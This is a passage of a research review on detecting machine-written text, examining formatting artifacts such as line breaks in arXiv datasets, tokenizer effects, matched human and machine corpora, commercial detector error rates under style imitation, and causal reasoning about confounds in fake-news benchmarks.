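The researchers tested three free detectors, none of them trained on the ten sets. The HC3 detector is a RoBERTa model trained on answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions. The GPT-2 detector, released by OpenAI in 2019, is a RoBERTa model trained on output from GPT-2. RADAR is a larger model trained against a paraphraser that was itself trained to evade it. In the table, "found" is the share of machine-written texts that the HC3 detector classified correctly before any change.

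| Documents | HC3: found | HC3: correct decisions reversed, net | HC3: score shift | GPT-2 detector: score shift | RADAR: score shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 31.8% | 45.3% | 0.200 | 0.137 | −0.006 |
| M4 arXiv | 36.6% | 57.9% | 0.267 | 0.121 | −0.019 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv | 44.4% | 42.3% | 0.207 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| IDMGSP | 47.8% | −33.9% | −0.171 | −0.005 | 0.046 |
| CHEAT | 63.2% | −1.6% | −0.010 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

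The HC3 detector relies on formatting most, the GPT-2 detector relies on it less, and RADAR hardly relies on it at all. RADAR's results also show why the second measure is useful. RADAR initially detected only 22.6% of the SemEval-2024 abstracts. Its corrected reliance score on them is 17.7%, which suggests moderate reliance, but its average score over all of them barely changes.

IDMGSP provides the best evidence that the HC3 detector responds to the line breaks themselves. In this dataset, the machine-written texts are the ones with line breaks, so the placebo adds line breaks. The placebo reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, while human formatting reversed only 7.9%. If the effect on the arXiv abstracts came only from the choice of texts in $T$, the effect should have had the same sign on IDMGSP. On CHEAT, where the two classes have similar formatting, the detector showed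 no reliable change.

Giving machine formatting to human-written texts that the detectors had classified correctly changed at most 2% of the classifications. All three detectors seem to treat wrapped lines as a sign of a human writer, without treating their absence as a sign of a machine. Somebody could therefore add line breaks to hide machine-written text from the HC3 detector, but a person wouldn't come under suspicion for leaving them out.

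Voznyuk and Grabovoy's abstract reports that re-wrapping reverses 20% to 27% of correct decisions, but their results section reports 42% to 58% beyond the placebo. The lower range matches the average score shift on the arXiv abstracts, 0.200 to 0.267, which isn't a share of decisions. It also happens to match the F1 that the probe loses to normalisation. The correct range for the share of decisions reversed is 42% to 58%.

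That figure is a share of only the abstracts that the HC3 detector caught. Before any formatting changes, the detector caught only about a third to less than half of the machine-written arXiv abstracts, so multiplying the two shares gives net reversals for 14% to 21% of all of them.

Across the ten sets, the probe's score has a rank correlation of 0.94 with how much the HC3 detector relies on formatting, although six of the sets derive from a common source and so aren't independent. The score doesn't predict how much performance a detector trained on one set will lose on the others (rank correlation −0.16). Running a probe before releasing a dataset is an easy way to find a shortcut, but a low score doesn't guarantee that detectors will transfer.

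### What the tokenizer removes

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before a language model processes it, and this step determines whether line breaks reach the detector. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps them. The tokenizer for DeBERTa-v3, another model that researchers often use for detection, discards line breaks and merges repeated spaces, so the model receives the same input for the original and normalised versions of an abstract.

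Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models on each set of arXiv abstracts and tested them on held-out abstracts from the same set.

| Training and test set | Probe | RoBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 arXiv | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

DeBERTa-v3 does about as well as the probe does on normalised text. RoBERTa scores much higher, but the RoBERTa models trained on arXiv abstracts had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on each of four other benchmarks that Voznyuk and Grabovoy describe as clean in format. A model gets that score by giving every text the same label. Presumably these models labelled every text machine-written, because the human texts in those benchmarks lack the line breaks that the models had learned to associate with human writing.

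Voznyuk and Grabovoy write that the probe beats a fine-tuned transformer on the arXiv abstracts by 0.18 to 0.31, but these results show that this is true only of DeBERTa-v3. RoBERTa equals the probe on two sets and beats it on the third. They also attribute the difference between the two models to their tokenizer families, although they tested only one model from each family. DeBERTa-v3's tokenizer uses SentencePiece, which developers can also configure to keep blank space, so the result may not hold for every model that uses SentencePiece.

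*M4* contained an early sign of the problem. A RoBERTa model trained on its arXiv abstracts was 100% accurate on other arXiv abstracts but 52.4% accurate on peer reviews. It flagged all the machine-written reviews, but its precision was only 33.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 63% of the human ones. The model was 91.5% accurate on Wikipedia articles and 95.9% accurate on answers from Reddit, so it can't have depended on a quirk of arXiv files alone. Either the human and machine-written texts from Wikipedia and Reddit also differ in formatting, or the model had also learned something about ChatGPT's writing.

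Duplicates are a minor problem here. M4 stores each human arXiv abstract about five times, once for each generator, but keeping near-duplicates on the same side of the split lowered RoBERTa's average score across the ten sets by only 0.005.

### Normalising before training

Dataset builders can easily prevent this problem by giving both classes the same formatting before release, and users can do the same with existing data. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the arXiv abstracts before training RoBERTa, its average macro-F1 on the four format-clean benchmarks rose from 0.333 to 0.652.

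The scores do improve, but from well below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. The gains imply final scores of about 0.74 for training on COLING-2025, 0.68 for SemEval-2024 and 0.53 for M4, so the detector trained on M4 abstracts still does little better than chance on other benchmarks. The four test benchmarks also seem to include IDMGSP, the only audited source outside the M4 family whose classes differ clearly in formatting.

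Across all ten training sets, normalisation lowered RoBERTa's average score on its own benchmark from 0.981 to 0.907 and raised its score on the others from 0.662 to 0.692. The researchers emphasise that the gap between the two shrank by a third, from 0.320 to 0.216, but most of that came from the lower score on its own benchmark. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better detector. When the researchers gave less weight to training examples that the probe could already classify, the gap fell further, to 0.179, but the scores on both kinds of benchmark were lower than with normalisation.

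This reweighting failed on the SemEval-2024 arXiv abstracts. The probe's confidence was about 99% on nearly every example, so almost no example kept any weight, and the detector gave every text the same label.

### Formatting in other kinds of text

The audit covers only English scientific writing, and its arXiv result comes from one processing pipeline. The three public detectors date from 2019 to 2023, and most of the generators are about as old. Voznyuk also works for Advacheck, a company that develops detectors and could benefit from evidence that free ones are unreliable. But anyone with the public datasets can count double spaces, so the central finding doesn't depend on trusting the researchers. With two colleagues, they had earlier written *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024), which concluded that every dataset they analysed failed at least one of their quality tests.

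*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with over six million texts from 11 models, covering news, recipes, film reviews and five other kinds of text. It tests whether detectors still recognise machine-written texts after small changes. One change adds blank lines between about half of the sentences without changing any words. *RAID* sets each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of human texts.

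| Detector | Machine texts found, original | Machine texts found, blank lines added |
|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 44.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-2 detector (base) | 59.1% | 56.9% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 73.7% |

The order is the same as in the audit, so the HC3 detector's weakness is not limited to scientific abstracts. But RAID gives this result only as an average over its eight kinds of text, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for news. Doubling some of the spaces between words reduced the HC3 detector's success rate even more, to 0.1%.

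Voznyuk and Grabovoy cite RAID as evidence that others had judged formatting effects to be small. The figures behind that judgement are in a 2025 paper by Dugan and colleagues on a competition that used RAID. They noticed that human abstracts contained regular line breaks and ChatGPT's didn't, and that all the generated recipes but none of the human ones had numbered steps. They cleaned the worst cases by hand and trained RoBERTa on both versions of the data. Its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67, a drop they call small but significant.

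The three-point loss may understate the effect of formatting. The cleaning removed only the most obvious formatting differences, so others could remain. RAID scores are also averages over eight kinds of text, and if the whole loss came from two of them, abstracts and recipes, it would be about 12 points in each. Dugan and colleagues don't treat their result as settling why the best systems in the competition found over 99% of the machine-written texts. Their small effect is compatible with the large one on the arXiv abstracts, because theirs is an average over a varied benchmark and the other comes from the sets where the artifact is strongest.

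Removing surface marks also weakened a detector of short posts. Zhou and Zhan trained it on top of an existing social media model, and its AUC on their matched disaster posts was 0.733. The AUC fell to 0.594 when they removed the differences they had identified in surface features.

### Paragraphs that are really lines

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) examined detectors by feature attribution instead of by changing texts. They used SHAP, which measures how far a detector's output for one text is from its average output and divides that difference among the features. They trained one group of detectors on COLING-2025 and another on data from the PAN 2025 competition, using 30 measurable properties of each text as features.

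The most important feature on PAN 2025 was the variety of parts of speech. On COLING-2025 it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how well the text compresses. The researchers take this lack of overlap as evidence that the detectors had learned characteristics of the datasets rather than of machine authorship. Transfer results partly support this conclusion. One classifier's F1 fell from 96.9 on PAN 2025 to 67.2 on COLING-2025, but classifiers trained on COLING-2025 did about as well on PAN 2025 as on COLING-2025.

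Pudasaini and colleagues call the paragraph count a formatting artifact. Their program counts every non-empty stretch of text between line breaks as a paragraph. The human texts that the detector classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs and a median length of 212 words. That is about 12 words per paragraph, roughly what fits on a line of 76 characters, so many of these paragraphs are probably wrapped lines, like those in the arXiv abstracts. The machine-written texts that the detector identified correctly had a median of one paragraph.

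In a sample of 10,000 test texts, the detector labelled 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written ones (74%) as machine-written. These mislabelled texts also had a median of one paragraph. Unlike the three public detectors in the audit, this one was more likely to label a text as machine-written if it had no line breaks.

The reported F1 of 80.25 hides this because it evidently covers only the machine-written class. The counts in the sample give an F1 of 0.81 for that class, and labelling every text machine-written would give 0.77. The macro-F1, the competition's official measure, is about 0.61. Pudasaini and colleagues therefore appear to compare two different measures when they claim seventh place on the leaderboard.

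SHAP attributions show which features a detector used on the original texts, but paragraph count correlates with the length and type of text, so some of its apparent importance may be due to those. A counterfactual test that re-wraps a text changes only the formatting, so any change in the detector's classification must come from that.

### Formatting that comes from the model

Some formatting differences come from how language models write rather than from how the texts were collected. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that models overuse long dashes because much of their training data is in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and emphasis. If that is right, long dashes are a real feature of machine writing, and a detector may fairly use them. Normalisation removes them along with the line breaks, so it can discard a little real evidence of authorship.

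The data alone may not show whether a formatting difference comes from a model's habit or from how the texts were processed. The RAID paper describes its recipes as containing numbered steps, which suggests that the human ones may have lost their numbers in processing, even though the numbered steps in generated recipes look like a model's habit. Checking the recipes on the site where people published them would settle the question. Even a real formatting habit is weak evidence about a single text, because a user can remove the formatting by pasting the text into a plain-text box or asking the model for plain paragraphs.

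## Do detectors still work when human and machine texts are matched?

Matching the formatting of human and machine texts does not remove other confounds, such as topic. Researchers therefore ask a model to write a counterpart to each human text, on the same subject and often of the same length. The best detectors make few errors on these pairs, but they miss far more machine text when the model also imitates a particular writer's style.

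### Writing a machine counterpart

Emi and Spero (2024) work for Pangram Labs, a company that sells a detector. Their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* describes how the company builds its training data, and it calls a request for a machine-written counterpart to a human document a mirror prompt. They warn that if a developer instead collects human documents and simply asks a model for the same number of new ones, a classifier trained on these texts can learn the model's choice of topics, its usual text length or its default level of sophistication.

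A mirror prompt takes such details from the original. For a business review, the prompt gives the star rating, business name and word count. For a student essay, the model first reads the essay and suggests a title, then writes an essay of the same length under that title. Some prompts also include the original's opening sentences, which lead the model to write in a more similar style. Emi and Spero delete stock openings such as "Sure! Here is an essay" and discard replies under 50 words, because most are refusals.

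They also use mirroring to correct the classifier's mistakes. After a first round of training, they run it on millions of human documents, sample those it wrongly flags, have a model write a counterpart to each, and train again on the enlarged set. The set then includes human texts that look machine-written alongside machine texts on the same subjects, so the classifier can't use subject to tell them apart. On held-out human news articles, the share wrongly flagged fell from 0.55% to 0.001%. The vendor reported this figure itself, and it covers only false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the classifier began to miss more machine text.

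A prompt controls only the features of a text that it mentions. The rest depends on the model, often including the register (the kind of language that suits an occasion, such as formal or chatty).

| What the prompt contains | What it fixes | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, category and date | Subject, period | Most facts, quotations, length, register |
| Abstract | Subject, main facts | Quotations, length, register |
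| Topic and word count | Subject, approximate length | Most facts, quotations, register |
| Opening sentences and word count | Subject, approximate length, some of the style | Later facts and quotations |

### Two news datasets from 2025

For *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) gave seven open-weight models the headline, category and date of each of 41,426 *HuffPost* articles from 2012 to 2022, producing 289,982 machine articles. The prompt also told the models to fill gaps with "contextually appropriate and fictitious details". Many of the machine articles are therefore false news as well as machine-written, because they tell invented stories under real headlines.

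Matching articles by headline gives them the same subject, but they still differ in length and readability. The human articles average 512 words and the machine ones 446, a gap of only about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the human articles vary far more in length, with a standard deviation of 334 words compared with about 73 for a typical model, so a very short or very long article is probably human. Readability differs even more. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the human articles average 63.8 and the machine ones 47.3. This gap is about 1.4 standard deviations, 14 times the usual threshold for balance. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a detector that used only readability would have an AUC of about 0.84.

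La Cava and Tagarelli report that telling human from machine articles "turned out to be apparently easy", with F1 scores consistently above 0.9, and they attribute this to differences in language. These scores are less impressive than they look because seven of every eight articles are machine-written and F1 here is an average weighted by class size. A program that labeled every article machine-written would score about 0.82.

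Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, prompted six models with the abstracts of *New York Times* articles. The dataset has 73,193 texts, of which 10,448 are the newspaper's own. An abstract contains more of an article's facts than a headline does, but it usually doesn't include quotations or the article's length.

Roy and colleagues' own baseline detector was only 53% accurate at telling human from machine texts, while a program that called every test article machine-written would be 86% accurate. The low score therefore mainly reflects a poor detector, though they take it as a sign that the task is hard. The detector has language models rewrite each text more concisely and counts the character edits, on the theory that models change human writing more. It calls a text human if all its edit counts exceed a threshold, which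 is the median of the training texts' largest counts. This rule can label up to about half the texts human, although only one in seven is. Longer texts also need more edits whoever wrote them, so a difference in length could affect the verdict.

Like ISOT's real articles, the human articles in each dataset all come from one outlet, so a detector could learn that outlet's house style instead of signs of human authorship.

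### Matching topic and length across six genres

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, drew their human texts from more varied sources. They collected 1,992 passages written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The prompt that Jabarian and Imas print specifies a topic and a word count.

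One of their examples shows how human and machine texts on the same topic can still differ. The original article reports on a North Dakota bill that would have given state legislators training in Native American culture. It names three senators and quotes two of them at length. The versions by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini name no senators and quote nobody. Claude Sonnet 4's version quotes two senators, Maria Rodriguez and James Mitchell, who do not appear in the original. Claude Opus 4 added criticism of the training's cost, although the original says that volunteers would have provided it for free. Two versions report the exact vote, 20 to 26, so the "topic" in the prompt must have included some of the article's facts.

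Jabarian and Imas say they matched length, variety of vocabulary and readability. For the news articles, their measurements support this only for length.

| News articles | Average words | Distinct words as a share of all words | School grade needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 460 | 0.62 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 458 | 0.66 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 451 | 0.70 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 436 | 0.69 | 16.5 |
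| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 431 | 0.65 | 12.9 |

The machine articles are two to five and a half grades harder to read than the human ones. For novels, the human excerpts are harder, with an average grade of 44.8 against about 9 for the machine ones. Jabarian and Imas explain that some of the old novels contain no full stops, so the readability program treated a whole excerpt as one sentence. A detector that only checked for full stops could identify those excerpts as human. Novels make up half the corpus, so some of the easy cases are easy because of how the files were prepared.

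Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The first figure in each cell below is the share of human passages that the detector wrongly flagged. The second is the share of passages it missed from whichever of the four models it detected least reliably.

| Genre | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |
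| Résumés | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |

On news, all three detectors were right at least 98% of the time for both human and machine articles. Errors were more common on short texts, which give a detector less evidence. The old GPT-2 detector, also tested on the matched pairs, had an AUC of 0.40 to 0.47 on news, slightly worse than guessing.

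The table makes the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold separately for each genre, using the same passages on which they measured the errors. They picked the threshold that maximised the gap between the share of machine passages caught and the share of human ones flagged. With a threshold of 0.5 for every detector and genre, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% and missed 0.3% to 2.9%. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% but missed 3% to 37%. Most of its misses were probably novel excerpts, because it scored Claude Opus 4's excerpts only 0.42 higher on average than the human ones.

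Jabarian and Imas also measured how many machine passages each detector would miss if it could flag at most 0.5% of human passages. Pangram missed under 0.4% for every model, and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them, apparently because it gave about 0.7% of the human passages the highest possible score, so no threshold could exclude those passages and still catch any machine text.

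About 160 passages in each class have fewer than 50 words. When I combine the genres, GPTZero missed between 2% and 16% of these short machine texts, depending on the model, and Pangram missed between 0.6% and 4%. There were evidently only nine short news items, since the percentages for them are all multiples of one ninth, so GPTZero's 44% miss rate on Claude Opus 4's items represents four misses and Pangram's 22% represents two. Some of the short texts are also trivially easy to detect. In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write the passage and offered to help with something else, and its refusal serves as the machine text. Emi and Spero's 50-word minimum is meant to remove such cases.

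Pangram had two possible advantages in this test. First, Jabarian and Imas generated their machine texts from a topic and length, nearly the same method Pangram uses for its training data. Second, their human texts come from public collections, including Amazon and Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg novels. Emi and Spero used reviews and books from the same sites in their benchmark and warn that commercial detectors have probably trained on common public datasets. If Pangram trained on some of these human passages, its low false-alarm rate would partly reflect memorization.

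### Genre conventions and false alarms

Matching by genre matters because people also write to a formula in some genres. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, studied this in 803 human texts from before 2022 and 1,079 machine texts, all in Russian. Before reading the texts, Kirichenko rated each source of human texts from 0 to 3 by how strictly its editorial rules standardise writing, which prevented a text from being called standardised because it sounded like a machine. Translations got no rating, because the original text constrains their form more than any editor does.

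A classifier then classified the human texts using 22 measures of style and formatting. Kirichenko trained and tested it on 18 splits, each of which kept some topic, source, model or genre out of training.

| Human texts | Level | Documents | Wrongly flagged, median split | Wrongly flagged, worst split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form prose | 0 | 180 | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| News | 1 | 152 | 1.3% | 6.6% |
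| Template-based web articles | 2 | 231 | 2.6% | 37.7% |
| Scientific papers | 3 | 167 | 6.6% | 52.1% |
| Translations | none | 73 | 3.4% | 12.3% |

The classifier wrongly flagged human-written scientific papers five times as often as human-written news. This fits the idea that formulaic human writing resembles machine writing, but the false-alarm rate doesn't rise steadily as writing becomes more formulaic. The classifier flagged free-form prose about as often as scientific papers, although that figure comes from only two splits.

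The classifier's results depended heavily on the genres in its training data. Kirichenko never trained on news, science or translations, so the human training texts were free-form prose, web articles or both. The worst split also held out web articles, which left only free-form prose. The classifier then flagged 31% of all the human test documents as machine-written, including more than half of the scientific papers. It had presumably learned that human writing looks like free-form prose, so it mistook formal human texts for machine-written ones.

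These data can't separate the effect of standardisation from that of genre, because each level of standardisation contains only one genre. The human and machine documents also have no sources in common. A classifier given only the source name ranked human and machine texts perfectly, with a median AUC of 1.0000, compared with 0.9973 for the classifier using style. But at its normal threshold, the source-name classifier typically flagged every human document from an unfamiliar source as machine-written.

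Kirichenko's comparison within the machine texts avoids these problems. The same model did the same writing task twice, once with a neutral brief and once with a strict editorial one. Under the strict brief, a style index with weights fixed in advance rose by 3.3 points out of 100, and the classifier's average probability of machine authorship rose by five percentage points. There was no clear change in how predictable the text was to a language model, or in the scores from a language model acting as judge. Because a machine wrote both versions, the rise can only come from the conditions of writing. It is small, but it suggests that the style index and the classifier partly measure how strictly a writer had to follow a format.

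### Topic, dialect and formality

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), who work for Superhuman, the maker of the writing assistant Grammarly, measured how several kinds of variation in English affect detectors. Each of their 208,166 pairs consists of a human text and a version rewritten by GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They kept a pair only if the embeddings of the two texts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Rewriting matches content more closely than prompting with a topic, because the model starts from the full text.

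Basu and colleagues tested four open-source detectors. The results below are for Desklib, which did best on most of the data. The paper defines its measures loosely, but its figures for Desklib are consistent with one another if "recall" on human texts means the share that Desklib classified as human.

| Texts | Human texts recognised | Machine texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Blog posts, ten topic groups | 85–90% | 57–76% |
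| Messages in Standard American English | 35% | 88% |
| Messages in African American English | 20% | 66% |
| Messages in Singaporean English | 26% | 67% |
| Sentences in standard English | 41% | 98% |
| The same sentences in Gen Z slang | 12% | 40% |

Dialect and formality greatly affect how often Desklib recognises human writing, while topic has little effect. Desklib flagged 80% of the human messages in African American English as machine-written, compared with 65% of those in Standard American English. The slang sentences give the cleanest comparison because each is paired with a standard English sentence of the same meaning. Desklib did worse than guessing on the slang sentences, flagging 88% of the human ones but only 40% of the machine ones.

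The large drop between blogs and messages reflects length as well as dialect, since messages are much shorter than blog posts. Length also seems to explain the other detectors' results. ZipPy, which classifies a text by how well it compresses alongside machine-written samples, labelled nearly every message human, whoever wrote it. RADAR's figures for the messages can't be right, because its precision of 0.32 and recall of 0.72 for Standard American English imply that it labelled more texts human than the test contained.

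Desklib also missed 24% to 43% of the machine-written blog posts, many more than the commercial detectors missed in Jabarian and Imas's test. Part of the gap must come from differences between the detectors. Some of it probably also comes from how the pairs were made, because a model that rewrites a person's blog post can keep the order of ideas and some of the phrasing.

### When the model copies the author's style

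In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI directly tested the three commercial detectors on style. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022. They came from 99 authors, 33 each for blogs, fiction and scientific papers.

The machine texts came in two versions of 297 passages each. For the first, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. For the second, Epoch AI reduced that piece to a plain request of a few words, such as one for a short story about a lost dog, and the same model wrote a passage from the request. The two versions therefore share a topic, a model and a genre, but the model had an author to imitate only in the first. The human passages match both versions on genre and approximate length, but not on topic.

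Epoch AI removed titles and headings from every passage so that detectors couldn't use layout. GPT-5.5 tended to write about one and a half times the requested length, so Epoch AI cut its long passages at the end of a sentence to keep detectors from using length. The cut passages stopped in the middle of a thought, which detectors could have used to identify them, so Epoch AI removed the last sentences of the other passages too.

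| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain machine texts missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style-matched machine texts missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| of which fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| of which blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| of which scientific papers | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

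The detectors missed at most 0.7% of the plain machine texts but 10% to 18% of the style-matched ones. Topic and genre cannot explain the rise, because the two versions share both. A general bias toward labeling texts as human cannot explain it either, because the detectors caught nearly every plain text at the same settings.

Together with Jabarian and Imas's results, this indicates fairly clearly that good detectors of machine text still make few errors when human and machine texts share a genre and a length, and even when they share a topic. They do noticeably worse when the machine text also shares an author's style, though all three still caught more than 80% of the style-matched texts. That result applies only to passages of about 500 words, one method of imitation and the detectors' default settings. Pangram and GPTZero can also return a "Mixed" verdict, meaning that a person wrote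 part of the text, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

Most of the undetected texts were scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter or more of the style-matched texts. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini but only one of Gemini's 33 fiction passages. With only 33 passages per model in each genre, the percentages are imprecise, but science was the hardest genre for all three detectors. The conventions of scientific prose may leave both people and models less room for a distinctive style.

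Formatting may also explain some of the misses. Epoch AI took its scientific passages from arXiv, which was also the source of the line-break artifacts in the M4 abstracts. Its description of the clean-up covers titles, headings and length but not line breaks or spacing. A model shown five passages with unusual spacing may copy that spacing, while a model given only a plain request has none to copy. Rescoring all the passages with the same spacing would show how many of the misses come from the prose.

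## Can matching remove the difference a detector should find?

When Epoch AI had models copy an author's style, detectors missed far more machine text. The copying presumably removed some of the models' own way of writing, which a detector ought to find. Matching fabricated articles to real ones could likewise remove differences that a detector should find. Whether it is safe to match a property depends on why the two classes differ in it.

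### Confounds and consequences

Statisticians draw such reasons as a causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. In a fake-news dataset, two kinds of path can link an article's provenance to its text:

$$\text{provenance}\leftarrow\text{collection}\rightarrow\text{topic}\rightarrow\text{text}$$

$$\text{provenance}\rightarrow\text{style}\rightarrow\text{text}$$

The upper path begins with the person who collected the data. If they took fake articles from political websites and real ones from a business newswire, their choice determined both the topic and the provenance of each article. Topic then predicts provenance, even though inventing a story did not change its topic. The lower path begins with the writer, who writes differently because the story is invented.

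Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain what happens when a researcher holds the middle variable fixed. On the upper path, fixing topic blocks an association unrelated to fabrication, as a benchmark builder wants. On the lower path, fixing style blocks the effect the researcher was looking for, an error the paper calls overcontrol bias. Fixing a variable that depends on style also blocks part of the effect. For example, readability scores depend partly on word length, so matching on readability would remove some of the difference in word length, the strongest cue in Jayson Blair's articles.

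Researchers can make this mistake without deliberately matching anything. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, gives the example of estimating how education affects wages from data on employed people only. Education also affects who has a job, so using only employed people adjusts for one of education's effects. A benchmark that includes only fabrications with a close real counterpart has the same flaw if inventing a story makes a close counterpart less likely.

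### One property can be either

Length is a confound in the Urdu collection Ax-to-Grind, where it reflects the builders' choice of sources. Blair's fabricated articles were also longer than his real ones, but the extra length may have come from the scenes he invented. Matching on length would improve the Urdu collection but might remove a real sign of fabrication from a corpus of Blair's work.

Topic can change roles in the same way. It is a confound when fact-checkers choose which celebrity rumours to examine. It is a consequence of fabrication if a dishonest reporter proposes stories about private grief because nobody will check them. It is a cause of fabrication if an editor assigns those stories and the reporter fakes them to avoid the travel. All three histories could produce the same table of topics and labels, so a benchmark builder can't tell them apart without knowing how the articles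 came to be written and collected.

### Three accounts of what to remove

Gardner and colleagues' standard, that no single feature should predict the label, needs no causal diagram. Gardner and colleagues turn it into a test of each word. If a word should appear equally often under two labels, and a share $\hat p$ of its $n$ appearances carry one of them, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}.$$

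If a word has a share of 52%, its $z$ is 0.4 after 100 appearances, which is well within chance, and 4 after 10,000. Even a slight bias in collection therefore becomes detectable in a large enough dataset. The test doesn't distinguish the outlet's name from a genuine sign of invention.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start instead from what would happen if an unwanted property $Z$ changed. Let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have read if $Z$ had been $z$. A detector $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

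$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. If $Z$ is the outlet, a story should get the same score whichever outlet had published it.

Nobody can observe the same story from every outlet, so Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that can be tested on ordinary data and depends on the direction of causation. Where the label shapes the text, as provenance does, an invariant detector's scores must have the same distribution for every value of $Z$ within each class. If $Z$ is topic, for example, fabricated political stories should score like fabricated economic ones, and likewise for real stories. The detector may still flag political stories more often if more of them are fabricated.

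A penalty for breaking this condition worked in their tests on product reviews. They altered common words such as "the" so that the alteration correlated with the rating, then reversed the alteration in test reviews. With the right penalty, 1.4% of predictions changed, compared with 2.8% at best for a penalty that forced scores to be equal overall.

An invariant detector ignores the parts of a text that depend on both the label and the unwanted property, such as a kind of vague sourcing that fabricators use mainly in political stories. Veitch and colleagues prove that it ignores these parts even when they would help in every setting.

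Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that a dataset can meet either standard without meeting the other. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts praise, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change a review's sentiment. If "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common, each word appears as often in praise as in complaint. No single word then predicts sentiment, but replacing "was" with "wasn't", or "delicious" with "disappointing", reverses it.

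Eisenstein would therefore remove features like "pizza", which predict the label but have no causal connection to it. Identifying them takes knowledge of the subject. When the label affects the text, Eisenstein suggests asking how the text would change if the label did. For fabricated news, this means asking whether a property would have been different if the same writer had reported the story for the same outlet instead of inventing it. A benchmark builder should match on or delete the outlet's photo credits, which would not have changed, but do neither with the number of traceable witnesses, which might well have changed.

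Later work has made both standards look harder to apply. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish irrelevant features, such as a film director's name, from necessary ones, such as "not", which a reader needs but can't rely on alone. Balancing the data made models' performance independent of irrelevant features but not of necessary ones, and deleting necessary features from a model's internal representation greatly reduced its accuracy.

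Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that the testable condition guarantees very little about individual cases. A detector could flag half of each outlet's articles, and so look independent of outlet, even though every verdict would have been reversed if the other outlet had published the story. They also prove, for discrete variables, that if the unwanted property influences everything in the input, the only invariant detectors are almost always those that give every input the same score. An outlet that chooses its subjects, edits its prose and sets its lengths comes close to influencing everything in its articles.

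### The argument for an unmatched test

False stories are not spread evenly across publishers. Among the articles BuzzFeed journalists checked, nearly all the fakes came from partisan publishers. Readers take an outlet's reputation into account, and a platform that ignored it would give up useful information. A matched set, with one real article for every fake, also differs greatly from the stream of articles a platform receives.

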